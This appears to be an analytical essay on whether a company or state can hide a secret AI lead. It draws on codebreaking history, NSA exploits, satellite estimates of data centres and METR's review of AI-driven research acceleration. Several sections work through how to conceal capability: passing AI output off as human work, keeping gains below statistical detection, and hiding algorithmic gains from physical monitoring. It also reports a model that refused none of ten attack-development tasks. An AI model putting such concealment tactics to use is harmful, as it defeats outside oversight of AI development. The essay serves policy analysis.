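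An owner who runs his own model has no supplier to report him. By the summer of 2026, other attackers could also avoid a supplier by downloading a model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing attacks, and it refused none of them. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models then on sale completed it in six or seven. A spy who switched from a rented American model to a downloaded Chinese one would have gained privacy but lost some capability. The state or company that built the best model could use it privately without that loss.

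Such simulations measure how well a model attacks, but not how well it avoids detection. The network in this simulation had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for steps that would have set off alarms on a real network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

### How long active tools can stay hidden

Breaking into a computer is an active attack in Shirey's sense, because the attacker sends something to the victim's machine. The history of hacking tools shows that victims often don't notice such attacks, although the simplest version of the objection implies that they should notice fairly soon.

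EternalBlue was a tool the NSA made to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Early versions sometimes crashed the computers they attacked, which worried its users because a crash might prompt an investigation. No victim is publicly known to have exposed it. The tool stayed secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft repaired the flaw in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry program used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers, many of them unrepaired, in about 150 countries.

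One victim may have noticed the NSA's tools and kept quiet. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a spying group called Buckeye, which others have linked to China, had been using versions of related tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely captured them during an attack and rebuilt them. If so, the NSA kept using tools that a rival had already discovered and copied, with no public sign of it. Years without a public complaint therefore don't show that nobody has noticed.

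EternalBlue may be an exception, remembered because it lasted so long. A better estimate comes from a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* covers more than 200 zero-day exploits. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it, and an exploit is a tool for using one. A private group had developed the exploits between 2002 and 2016 and let RAND examine its records. The exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. A quarter failed within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a collection.

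If the risk of losing an exploit is the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years means that its chance of surviving any one year is

$$e^{-1/6.9} \approx 0.87$$

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this figure lies between persistence and stealth, because it covers exploits whether or not they were in use. It is a little higher than the persistence of 0.8 in the earlier calculations, where the best policy was often to use the resource immediately. But the sample came from one group, whose members may have been unusually good at picking flaws that others would miss.

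These figures are from before AI models could search for flaws on a large scale. If AI searches now found 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each year and maintainers repaired them at once, an exploit's chance of surviving a year would fall from 0.87 to about 0.61, and its average life from 6.9 years to about two. If maintainers repaired only 12 per cent of the flaws that AI found, which was the share for Anthropic's reports in November, the average life would be about five and a half years. The 30 per cent is invented, and the 12 per cent understates the final share because many of the reports were recent. Still, a flaw that a model has found remains usable until somebody repairs it and users install the repair.

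Z.ai's figures sometimes cause confusion here. The company said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and that they had gone undiscovered for an average of 26.6 years. Z.ai counted from when a programmer made the mistake, whereas RAND counted from when an attacker, or a group that supplied attackers, first found the flaw. Z.ai's figure shows that AI can find mistakes that people had overlooked for decades, including some that a spy agency might already have been using, but not how much longer an agency can expect to keep using a flaw it finds today. When news.baeke.info reported the figures, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential.

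Evidence from 2026 suggests that zero-days are becoming shorter-lived, at least in software whose owners can repair it quickly. Mozilla closed 271 flaws in one release, and any spy agency that had been using one of them lost it, even if nobody else knew the agency had it. Nobody has yet repeated RAND's study with exploits from the AI period, so we can only guess at the size of the change. An AI model could also help its owner find new flaws as fast as old ones are lost. The owner would then keep the same ability to break into computers, even though each tool worked for only a short time.

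### What a proof gives away

Some results reveal an ability at once and beyond reasonable doubt. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Others could therefore verify it without trusting Anthropic or having access to the model, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

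A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because nobody can have leaked the answer to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. But outsiders could learn very little from this proof about how Anthropic had built the model. It contains no record of the computing power or data used in training, or of how many attempts failed first. Even the way Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work is not in the Lean code. People know about that from Alpöge's account, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

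Stevens could learn much more from Flame's forged certificate, because the secret method had shaped it. A proof has to be valid, and many different search methods could have led to the same one. The first version's 17 million lines did suggest a machine, since no mathematician would write that much by hand. But a version that appeared on 25 November needed only 76,000 lines, so its length gave less of a hint that a machine had written it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed the short version too.

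A rival who sees the published proof learns that the problem has a solution and that a model can find it, which may persuade him to spend more on similar research. The proof also gives him some idea of how strong the model's ability is, but Anthropic can still keep secret how that ability works.

A developer can also keep a result such as a proof to itself. Other people see a proof only when somebody publishes it, whereas they might notice the effects of a new engine or weapon without being told.

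### Results that pass for skilled human work

Most useful results are less conspicuous than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and many would look the same if a capable person had produced them. Mythos Preview helped a bank, one of Anthropic's partners, stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. To the thief, this would have looked just as if an alert bank employee had stopped the transfer. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Outsiders might never have learned of them if the company hadn't talked about it.

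Legal advice, a negotiating position or a trading strategy produced by AI can pass for human work. A single report of a software flaw can too, if an employee signs it. Thousands of such reports from the same company are harder to pass off as human work, because people know roughly how many a human team can write.

Suppose a research institute secretly uses an AI model and publishes the results under its scientists' names. A competitor begins with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the institute has such a model. He thinks a major discovery in a given year is 20 times as likely if it does. After one discovery the odds are 1 to 50, and he will probably still credit the scientists. After a second they are 2 to 5, and after a third they are 8 to 1. This calculation treats the discoveries as independent evidence. If all three came from one brilliant new employee, the competitor should be less suspicious.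 The institute could publish only one of the discoveries, but it would then lose whatever it hoped to gain by publishing the others.

Scientists who publish an AI's results as their own also have to defend them. Colleagues will ask how they thought of an idea and what they tried first, and someone who was given the answer may struggle to reply. A model can prepare them for some of these questions. Hiding the AI's role works best where people rarely ask, as in finance, where firms with unusual profits are expected to keep their methods secret.

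Progress in public AI makes a secret model easier to hide in one respect. Five years ago, if an unknown company had suddenly repaired hundreds of obscure flaws or solved a famous mathematical problem, it would have been hard to explain without a secret. Now the company could simply have used a model anyone can buy. As public models improve, an impressive result becomes weaker evidence of a secret model, and its likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. An owner whose secret model is only a few months ahead can attribute its results to a public one.

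## One target or many: how generality affects secrecy

Generality can make a secret AI lead harder or easier to hide. A general model can produce results in many fields, and an owner who passes them off as human work has to do so each time. But the owner can also choose uses that few people watch, or spread small gains over many tasks. Some codebreaking methods are also far more general than a set of Enigma keys.

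### The risk from repeated use

Suppose each use of a secret capability carries an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the secret survives n uses is then

$$(1-0.01)^n$$

If each use has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the secret, the chance that it stays secret is 90 per cent after 10 uses, about 50 per cent after 69, and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. More observers raise the risk in the same way. If a hundred people see each result, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of realising where it came from, ten results are as dangerous as a thousand results seen by one person each.

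To have an even chance of keeping a secret through 1,000 independent uses, its owner has to keep the risk of exposure from each use below about 0.07 per cent. The Allies acted on Ultra for years without losing it, which suggests that their cover kept the risk of each action very low, or that the risks were not independent.

The risks of separate uses are rarely independent in practice, because the same circumstances affect many uses at once. Suppose there is an even chance that no rival is looking for the secret, in which case using it is safe. If a rival is looking, each use carries a 2 per cent risk of exposure. Overall, the first use carries a 1 per cent risk, but the secret has a 50 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 uses, compared with 0.004 per cent if each use carried an independent 1 per cent risk. If the secret survives the first 100 uses, its owner can be 88 per cent confident that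 nobody is looking, provided he would know if he had lost it. The NSA may not have known when Buckeye copied its hacking tools.

Correlation can also hurt the owner. A rival who discovers that one result came from a secret model can re-examine earlier results he had credited to the owner's clever employees, and may then uncover the model's role in all of them at once.

The owner can also avoid the riskiest uses. Suppose 900 of his 1,000 possible uses carry a risk of 0.01 per cent each, and the other 100 carry just under 10 per cent each. The average is still about 1 per cent, but if he makes only the 900 safer uses, he has a 91 per cent chance of keeping the secret. A codebreaker can likewise choose which decrypts to act on, but the owner of a general model can also work in fields where his rivals are not present. Whether leaving out the risky hundred is worthwhile depends on what they include.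 If they include the new engine and the new weapon, he may lose most of the secret's value.

### Gains too small to notice

Suppose a company normally wins half of its contract bids, and a secret model raises this to 55 per cent. A competitor who counts the results will need many of them before he can distinguish the improvement from luck. NIST's *Sample sizes required* covers the standard calculation for comparing a success rate with a known earlier rate. If the rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the number of cases needed is roughly

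$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed (5 per cent significance), and the 0.84 gives the competitor an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change (80 per cent power). For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, he needs about 780 comparable bids. Smaller gains take much longer to notice, and the owner ends up with more of them:

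| Success rate rises from 50 per cent to | Cases needed | Extra successes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 52 per cent | 4,900 | 98 |
| 55 per cent | 780 | 39 |
| 60 per cent | 190 | 19 |
| 75 per cent | 29 | 7 |

The competitor needs even more cases if he also has to estimate the earlier rate. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389 cases before and 389 after to distinguish 50 from 60 per cent. To distinguish 50 from 55 per cent, the same kind of calculation gives about 1,565 in each period. By then the company may have changed its staff, prices or products, so the earlier bids may no longer be comparable.

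Small differences between models are easier to detect when outsiders can test the models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap between two models. Both models answer the same questions and partly agree on which ones are hard, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. If each model answered different questions, the evaluator would need about 1,450. Even so, *evalci* (2026) warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. A competitor who suspects that a rival has a hidden model has a harder task, because he cannot rerun last year's bids with and without it.

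A general model lets its owner take a small gain in each of many fields. Suppose he gains five percentage points in each of twenty fields, and each field produces 100 cases a year. Someone watching one field has about a 17 per cent chance of noticing the gain within a year, while someone who combined all 2,000 cases would have a chance of over 99 per cent. But bankers, lawyers and engineers seldom compare their figures, and an analyst would first have to guess which fields to combine. If he tested the twenty fields separately, he would get one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

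Noticing a gain also doesn't show what caused it. A company that wins 55 per cent of its bids may have hired a better sales manager, so even a solid statistical result may be only weak evidence that it has a secret model.

Generality also gives the owner an ordinary reason to have its equipment and staff. A German expert who understood a bombe would have known what it was for. An AI developer, however, can openly buy chips and hire mathematicians because it needs them for the models it sells. Rivals can still learn something from the size of its data centres, but they learn much less about what it uses them for.

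### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

Differential cryptanalysis works against many ciphers, whereas a set of Enigma keys opened only one network. IBM knew of the technique for about sixteen years before others published it.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 to protect data such as messages between cash machines and banks, and the US government made it a national standard in 1977. DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits (zeros and ones), using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of scrambling. In each round it combines half of the block with part of the key, then uses the result to look up numbers in eight tables called S-boxes.

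It combines message and key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The message pieces 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places, so their difference is 1100. If the key is 0111, XOR turns them into 1101 and 0001, whose difference is also 1100. Because the key doesn't change the difference, a cryptanalyst can follow it without knowing the key.

The S-boxes do change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first S-box. When two inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of them occurs a quarter of the time. The cryptanalyst therefore chooses many pairs of messages with a suitable difference, gets the target's machine to encrypt them, and then looks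 for pairs whose encrypted versions differ as predicted. He uses those pairs to work out parts of the key.

The prediction is less likely to hold with each extra round. The attack on all sixteen rounds of DES in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. That made DES safe from the method in practice, but many other ciphers were not. FEAL-8, from the Japanese company NTT, could be broken with about 128 chosen messages. Biham and Shamir also broke or weakened Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI and Lucifer, and found collisions in a version of the hash function Snefru within three minutes on a personal computer. Several of these systems appeared long after 1974, so anyone who had the method then could later have used it against them. But using it would often have been harder to keep secret than reading Enigma,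 because the attacker usually has to get messages of his own choosing encrypted.

Coppersmith, who helped design DES, writes that IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked "against many ciphers" and would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. He does not say whether the NSA used the method to read foreign messages. Outsiders began publishing parts of the idea in 1988, and Biham and Shamir soon developed it into a general method. Coppersmith told them about IBM's earlier discovery shortly before their book went to the publisher.

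Anyone could study the S-boxes in the meantime, and people soon noticed that they were not random. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes a meeting of 42 specialists in September 1976. IBM's Walter Tuchman told them that the designers had chosen the S-boxes to strengthen the cipher and had inadvertently used classified design principles, which the NSA had asked IBM not to reveal. John Scantlin, whose company was considering DES for large money transfers, worried that the S-boxes might conceal a trap door, a deliberate weakness known only to the designers. A specialist from Bell Labs wanted to replace them with random ones. Biham and Shamir later found that random S-boxes would have made DES very easy to break.

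The S-boxes were a trace of the secret method, much as Flame's forged certificate was. By November 1976 outside researchers had worked out several of the design rules, but not the attack the rules were meant to stop. They would also have expected to see structure in the S-boxes if the NSA had planted a weakness. Most people at the meeting accepted Tuchman's explanation but could not check it. They could tell from the S-boxes that somebody knew something about ciphers that they didn't, but the method still took more than a decade to become public.

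### One prime number, many servers

A more recent example concerns Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. The computers use a prime number and a starting number that are both public, say 11 and 2. One computer picks a secret exponent, 4, and sends the remainder when 2⁴ is divided by 11, which is 5. The other picks 3 and sends the remainder for 2³, which is 8. The first then raises 8 to the power 4, the second raises 5 to the power 3, and each divides its result by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key.

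An eavesdropper sees 11, 2, 5 and 8, and has to find one of the exponents. With such a small prime, he could make a table of the remainders when 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on are divided by 11. The same table would work against everybody who used 11 and 2. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, so a complete table is impossible. But with the number field sieve, the best method known, an attacker can also do most of the work once for each prime, building a large database, and then find individual keys fairly quickly.

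*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) gives an updated account of Logjam, an attack on internet connections that the researchers announced in 2015. They attacked 512-bit primes, which some servers still accepted because of old American export rules. The preparation took seven days for each prime, after which finding a key took about 70 seconds. Among the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same prime. Logjam was an active attack, because the attacker had to alter the messages between browser and server to make them use the weak prime.

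Adrian and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could do by breaking 1,024-bit primes, which were much more widely used. In early 2015, breaking one such prime would have allowed passive eavesdropping on 17.9 per cent of the most popular websites that used HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. With active tampering, the figure rose to 37.1 per cent. Breaking a second prime would have exposed 66 per cent of virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry private traffic over the internet, and 26 per cent of servers using SSH, a system for controlling computers remotely.

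The researchers did not carry out the 1,024-bit attack. In 2019 they estimated that special hardware to prepare for one prime a year would cost roughly $13 million, far below their 2015 estimate of hundreds of millions. They warned that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, the cost would be small for the NSA, since the American budget for codebreaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012. The largest search in the 512-bit preparation had run in the idle time of 2,000 to 3,000 ordinary processor cores, so somebody watching those computers would have had little reason to suspect an attack on the internet.

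Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency could decrypt VPN traffic by listening alone. Adrian and colleagues thought that breaking a 1,024-bit prime would explain this, though they could not rule out other methods. Their strongest evidence was that the NSA's process seemed to work on many VPNs, whoever owned them. An agency that had broken into computers one at a time would be less likely to have such a general process. This generality became evidence only after the leak, because the VPNs' owners could not have seen it in their own traffic.

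One publication can also spoil a general method against many targets at once. After the Logjam announcement, the main browsers stopped accepting the shortest primes, which protected their users whether or not anyone had attacked them.

### Which comparison is fair

The fair comparison for one day's Enigma keys is a single AI application, such as a model that its owner uses only to prepare for one set of trade talks. The owner can use either one with suitable cover, and neither creates many occasions for exposure. Comparing the keys with a general AI model would match one of the narrowest codebreaks with the broadest kind of AI capability.

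A general AI model is comparable to a general cryptanalytic method. This comparison is the more important one because people who worry about a secret AI lead usually have general models in mind. Both can work against targets that did not exist when their owner first had them, and other researchers can discover either one independently. The history of differential cryptanalysis shows that such a secret can last for many years, even while experts study the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher whose design it had influenced.

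The main remaining difference between a codebreak and a general AI model is what they produce. On the 2015 figures, breaking one prime could have given access to traffic on about 1.7 million VPN servers, but it would have produced only readable messages. If reading one message carries no risk of exposure, neither does reading a million. A general model can also produce software, designs and scientific results, many of which other people will see. Generality therefore threatens secrecy mainly by adding uses that others can see, while having many targets does little harm on its own. An owner who used the model only to read and advise could keep much of the codebreaker's secrecy, but would have to give up most of the model's other uses.

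## AI used only inside the company or state that built it

An AI developer can put its best model to valuable work without giving outsiders access to it. The model can write the code for experiments, run them and help train a better model, which then does the same work. This possibility is the strongest objection to the claim that a developer cannot use advanced AI without revealing it. The developer benefits from using the model every day, but each use produces only research results and another model, and it can keep both secret.

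Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and gave only to its own engineers. At the time, AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. They ask why a company would give competitors a tool that could speed up the competitors' research too. Google was open about its assistant, but a company with a much better one might keep it secret.

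### Why a secret project might succeed

A large developer already has most of what it would need to hide such a project. Rivals know about its data centres, but these look the same whether the models inside are answering customers or running experiments. It can keep selling older models, which brings in money and makes the business look normal. If AI systems do most of the research, only a few people need to know how fast it is going. The project may also need to stay hidden for only a few months, if its models are far ahead of everyone else's by then.

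The AI Futures Project expects that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. The leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and enemies at home or abroad who might try to stop them. The essay's author used to think that announcing a milestone would make rivals speed up, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can either way. If so, the owner would lose little by being open, as in the earlier calculations with a low L. But leaders who fear a reaction may hide a project whether or not that reaction would come.

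The argument has some weak points. The AI Futures Project concedes that secrecy might fail if the training was hard to conceal, for example because the model had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. A company that hides its best work will also find it harder to raise money and recruit staff. A state has less trouble with money, since it can pay for the project from its own budget.

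The owner also won't be satisfied with internal use forever, because it wants a better model mainly for what the model can eventually do outside, such as earning money or winning a war. Internal use lets the owner delay the visible effects until it is ready, and its lead may grow in the meantime.

### How long models have stayed unannounced

The AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months pass between when a capability first exists and when it is announced. This is hard to check because developers seldom publish the dates. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced six weeks after its employees first used it. The gap would reach three months only if the model had existed for about seven weeks before that first use.

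The long delay for OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model came between its announcement and its release. OpenAI said in July that the model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. At the end of August, Delaney and Acharya still expected its release to be months away. So rivals knew roughly what the model could do long before they could test it.

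The ability that matters most here, speeding up AI research, took longer to become public. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic had published its own, lower estimate of the speed-up in August, so a sceptical reader of that report could have suspected this sooner.

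Developers eventually disclosed all of these models. If a company has been hiding a model since early 2025, nobody outside the company has a date for it, and any average of the known gaps is too short.

The same gap can also hide more progress than it used to. If a developer's models improve twice as fast as before, six months of secrecy hides what would once have been a year of progress. Competition, however, encourages early release. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models on a faster schedule that autumn. A company that releases models this often has less time to keep each one to itself.

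### Estimating a data centre from satellite images

The usual reply is that frontier AI needs too many chips and too much electricity to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on this argument to judge that China would notice an American superintelligence project. Outsiders can learn a lot from a data center's buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) show how the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia without going inside.

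Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images of the site and identified the cooling towers and chillers on and around the buildings. From the type, size and number of these units, they estimated how much heat could be removed, and so how much power the computers could use. The total for four buildings was 286 megawatts. They left out the northern part of the site, where the buildings look nearly the same from above but have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so those buildings probably do not contain many.

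Next they checked whether the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning while the satellite records one colour after another. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.

To work out which chips were inside, they compared the date when each building started up with Huawei's chip sales four months earlier. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, so

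$$105{,}000 \times 0.76 \approx 80{,}000$$

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists its computers at 946 megawatts. If the three running buildings at Horinger account for three-quarters of its 286 megawatts, Colossus 2 has only about 4.4 times as much power. Most of the remaining difference comes from Nvidia's newer chips, which do far more work per megawatt than Huawei's. An analyst who could see the cooling towers but knew nothing about the chips would have badly underestimated the gap in computing capacity.

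Permits can provide a second estimate in places where builders have to publish them. For example, a hypothetical application for 40 backup generators of 3 megawatts each suggests a site of up to 120 megawatts, or less if some are spares. A permit can also reveal a data centre before it is built. Spending and sales figures help catch large mistakes. The chips that Epoch AI estimated were at Horinger amount to about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable. A figure above 100 per cent would have meant there was an error.

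This is good evidence against a state secretly building an enormous new data centre, but much weaker evidence against a developer secretly changing what it does in a large data centre it already has.

### A better algorithm in the same buildings

The amount of useful work a developer gets from its chips depends on its methods as well as on the number of chips:

$$\text{effective computing} = \text{physical computing} \times \text{efficiency of the methods}$$

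Satellite images provide evidence only about the physical computing. Suppose a developer with a site like Horinger needs all of its 81,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days to train a model. Its researchers then find a method that needs only a third as many calculations. The developer can now use the 90 days to train three such models, or one much better one. Either way, the chips run all the time and use the same electricity as before, and the cooling towers remove the same heat.

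To match the threefold efficiency gain by adding chips, the developer would need 243,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger's current density, that means six more buildings like the three now running, which any analyst with recent images would notice. The efficiency gain itself would change nothing visible from above, so the images give no evidence for or against it (a likelihood ratio of 1). If the analyst cannot rule out such a gain, the upper end of his range for the site's effective computing rises from 141,000 to 423,000 H100-equivalents, while the lower end stays at 36,000.

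Research that leads to a better method can also be small in scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. At 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip, a reasonable rate for an H100, eight H100s would complete that many calculations in less than four days. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, and no known method could find every such server in the world.

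Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. A small hidden team would therefore need far more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. A group without its own data centre would struggle to get them, but a company like Google or Anthropic can run the large tests on chips that everybody knows it has.

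An outsider also cannot see whether a data centre is serving customers or running research. They might estimate the research share by subtracting customer use from the total. Suppose they think customers use 60 per cent of a developer's chips, give or take 20 points. That leaves 20 to 60 per cent, which may be only enough to train the developer's next public model, or may be plenty for a secret one as well. If the developer suddenly moved chips from customers to research, customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits on use, but they would notice the same things if the product had become more popular and the company was short of chips.

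### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of internal use is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR needed Anthropic's help to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

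METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, an index combining scores from many tests, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

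METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so somebody watching Anthropic's data centres from above would have had little reason to suspect it. Testing the company's public models would not have confirmed the change either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from those models alone could be consistent with a single jump in performance with Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. He thinks scores from internal models rule this out.

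Even well-informed people had underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Yet six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a document published with its model Opus 5.5. Outsiders therefore knew that AI was helping and were mainly unsure how much.

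The size matters because a lead builds up over time. Suppose a developer works in secret for a time t, at r times the speed of its rivals. Measured in months of the rivals' progress, it gains

$$\text{extra lead} = (r-1)\times t$$

If the developer works at twice its rivals' speed for six months, it gains six months on them. At 1.3 times their speed it gains less than two months, and at three times it gains a year. A rival who knew everything in METR's public report, and assumed that nobody else had sped up, could not tell which of these figures was closest to the truth.

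Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An analyst cannot get most of this from satellite images either. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried the headline figure on the day the report came out, so the public learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving but very little about how it was achieving that speed.

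During the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. An organisation that depends on a company's permission can be stopped from examining a question halfway through, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

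Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither they nor METR were sure how to fit it together. Hut 8's codebreakers, by contrast, knew they had found the right settings when the decrypted message was in German. A developer may not know how large its lead is, particularly if its rivals are also hiding their best models. It could keep quiet about an advantage it doesn't have, or give away a real one because it thinks everybody is at the same level.

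The wording of public reports can also hide information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it would have been equally true of a speed-up of 1.3, so readers could learn little from it beyond the fact that the effect was significant.

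### Google's and OpenAI's accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment in its organisation.

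Visible activity is not a reliable sign that a company's internal progress is accelerating. A company can use AI to write most of its code without moving faster overall, perhaps because writing code was not what had been holding it up. It can also launch models in quick succession without having found a faster way to improve them.

On 29 November, however, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term usually suggests AI systems that build their own successors, but the newspaper uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. This meaning fits the October account fairly well, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall rate of progress stays on its old trend. The situation may also have changed in the weeks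 between the two statements, or the company may have had different reasons for making them. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because Google DeepMind's index is internal.

OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. They cover how much its staff use AI agents, how this compares with the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. They also include a capability index like the one METR used at Anthropic.

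Three leading American AI developers publicly discussed their internal use of AI within about two months of each other. This counts against the idea that companies will automatically hide it. But each company chose what to measure and publish, and one that had found something much more valuable could have published the same charts and left that out.

### Legal duties to report internal use

A law can force a developer to tell the government about risks from models it uses internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers. But the summaries are exempt from public records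 requests, so California officials can know about an internal model while rivals and the public don't. And because the summaries cover catastrophic risk, a model that was a year ahead of its competitors at designing chips might not appear in one if its developer did not think it could cause a catastrophe.

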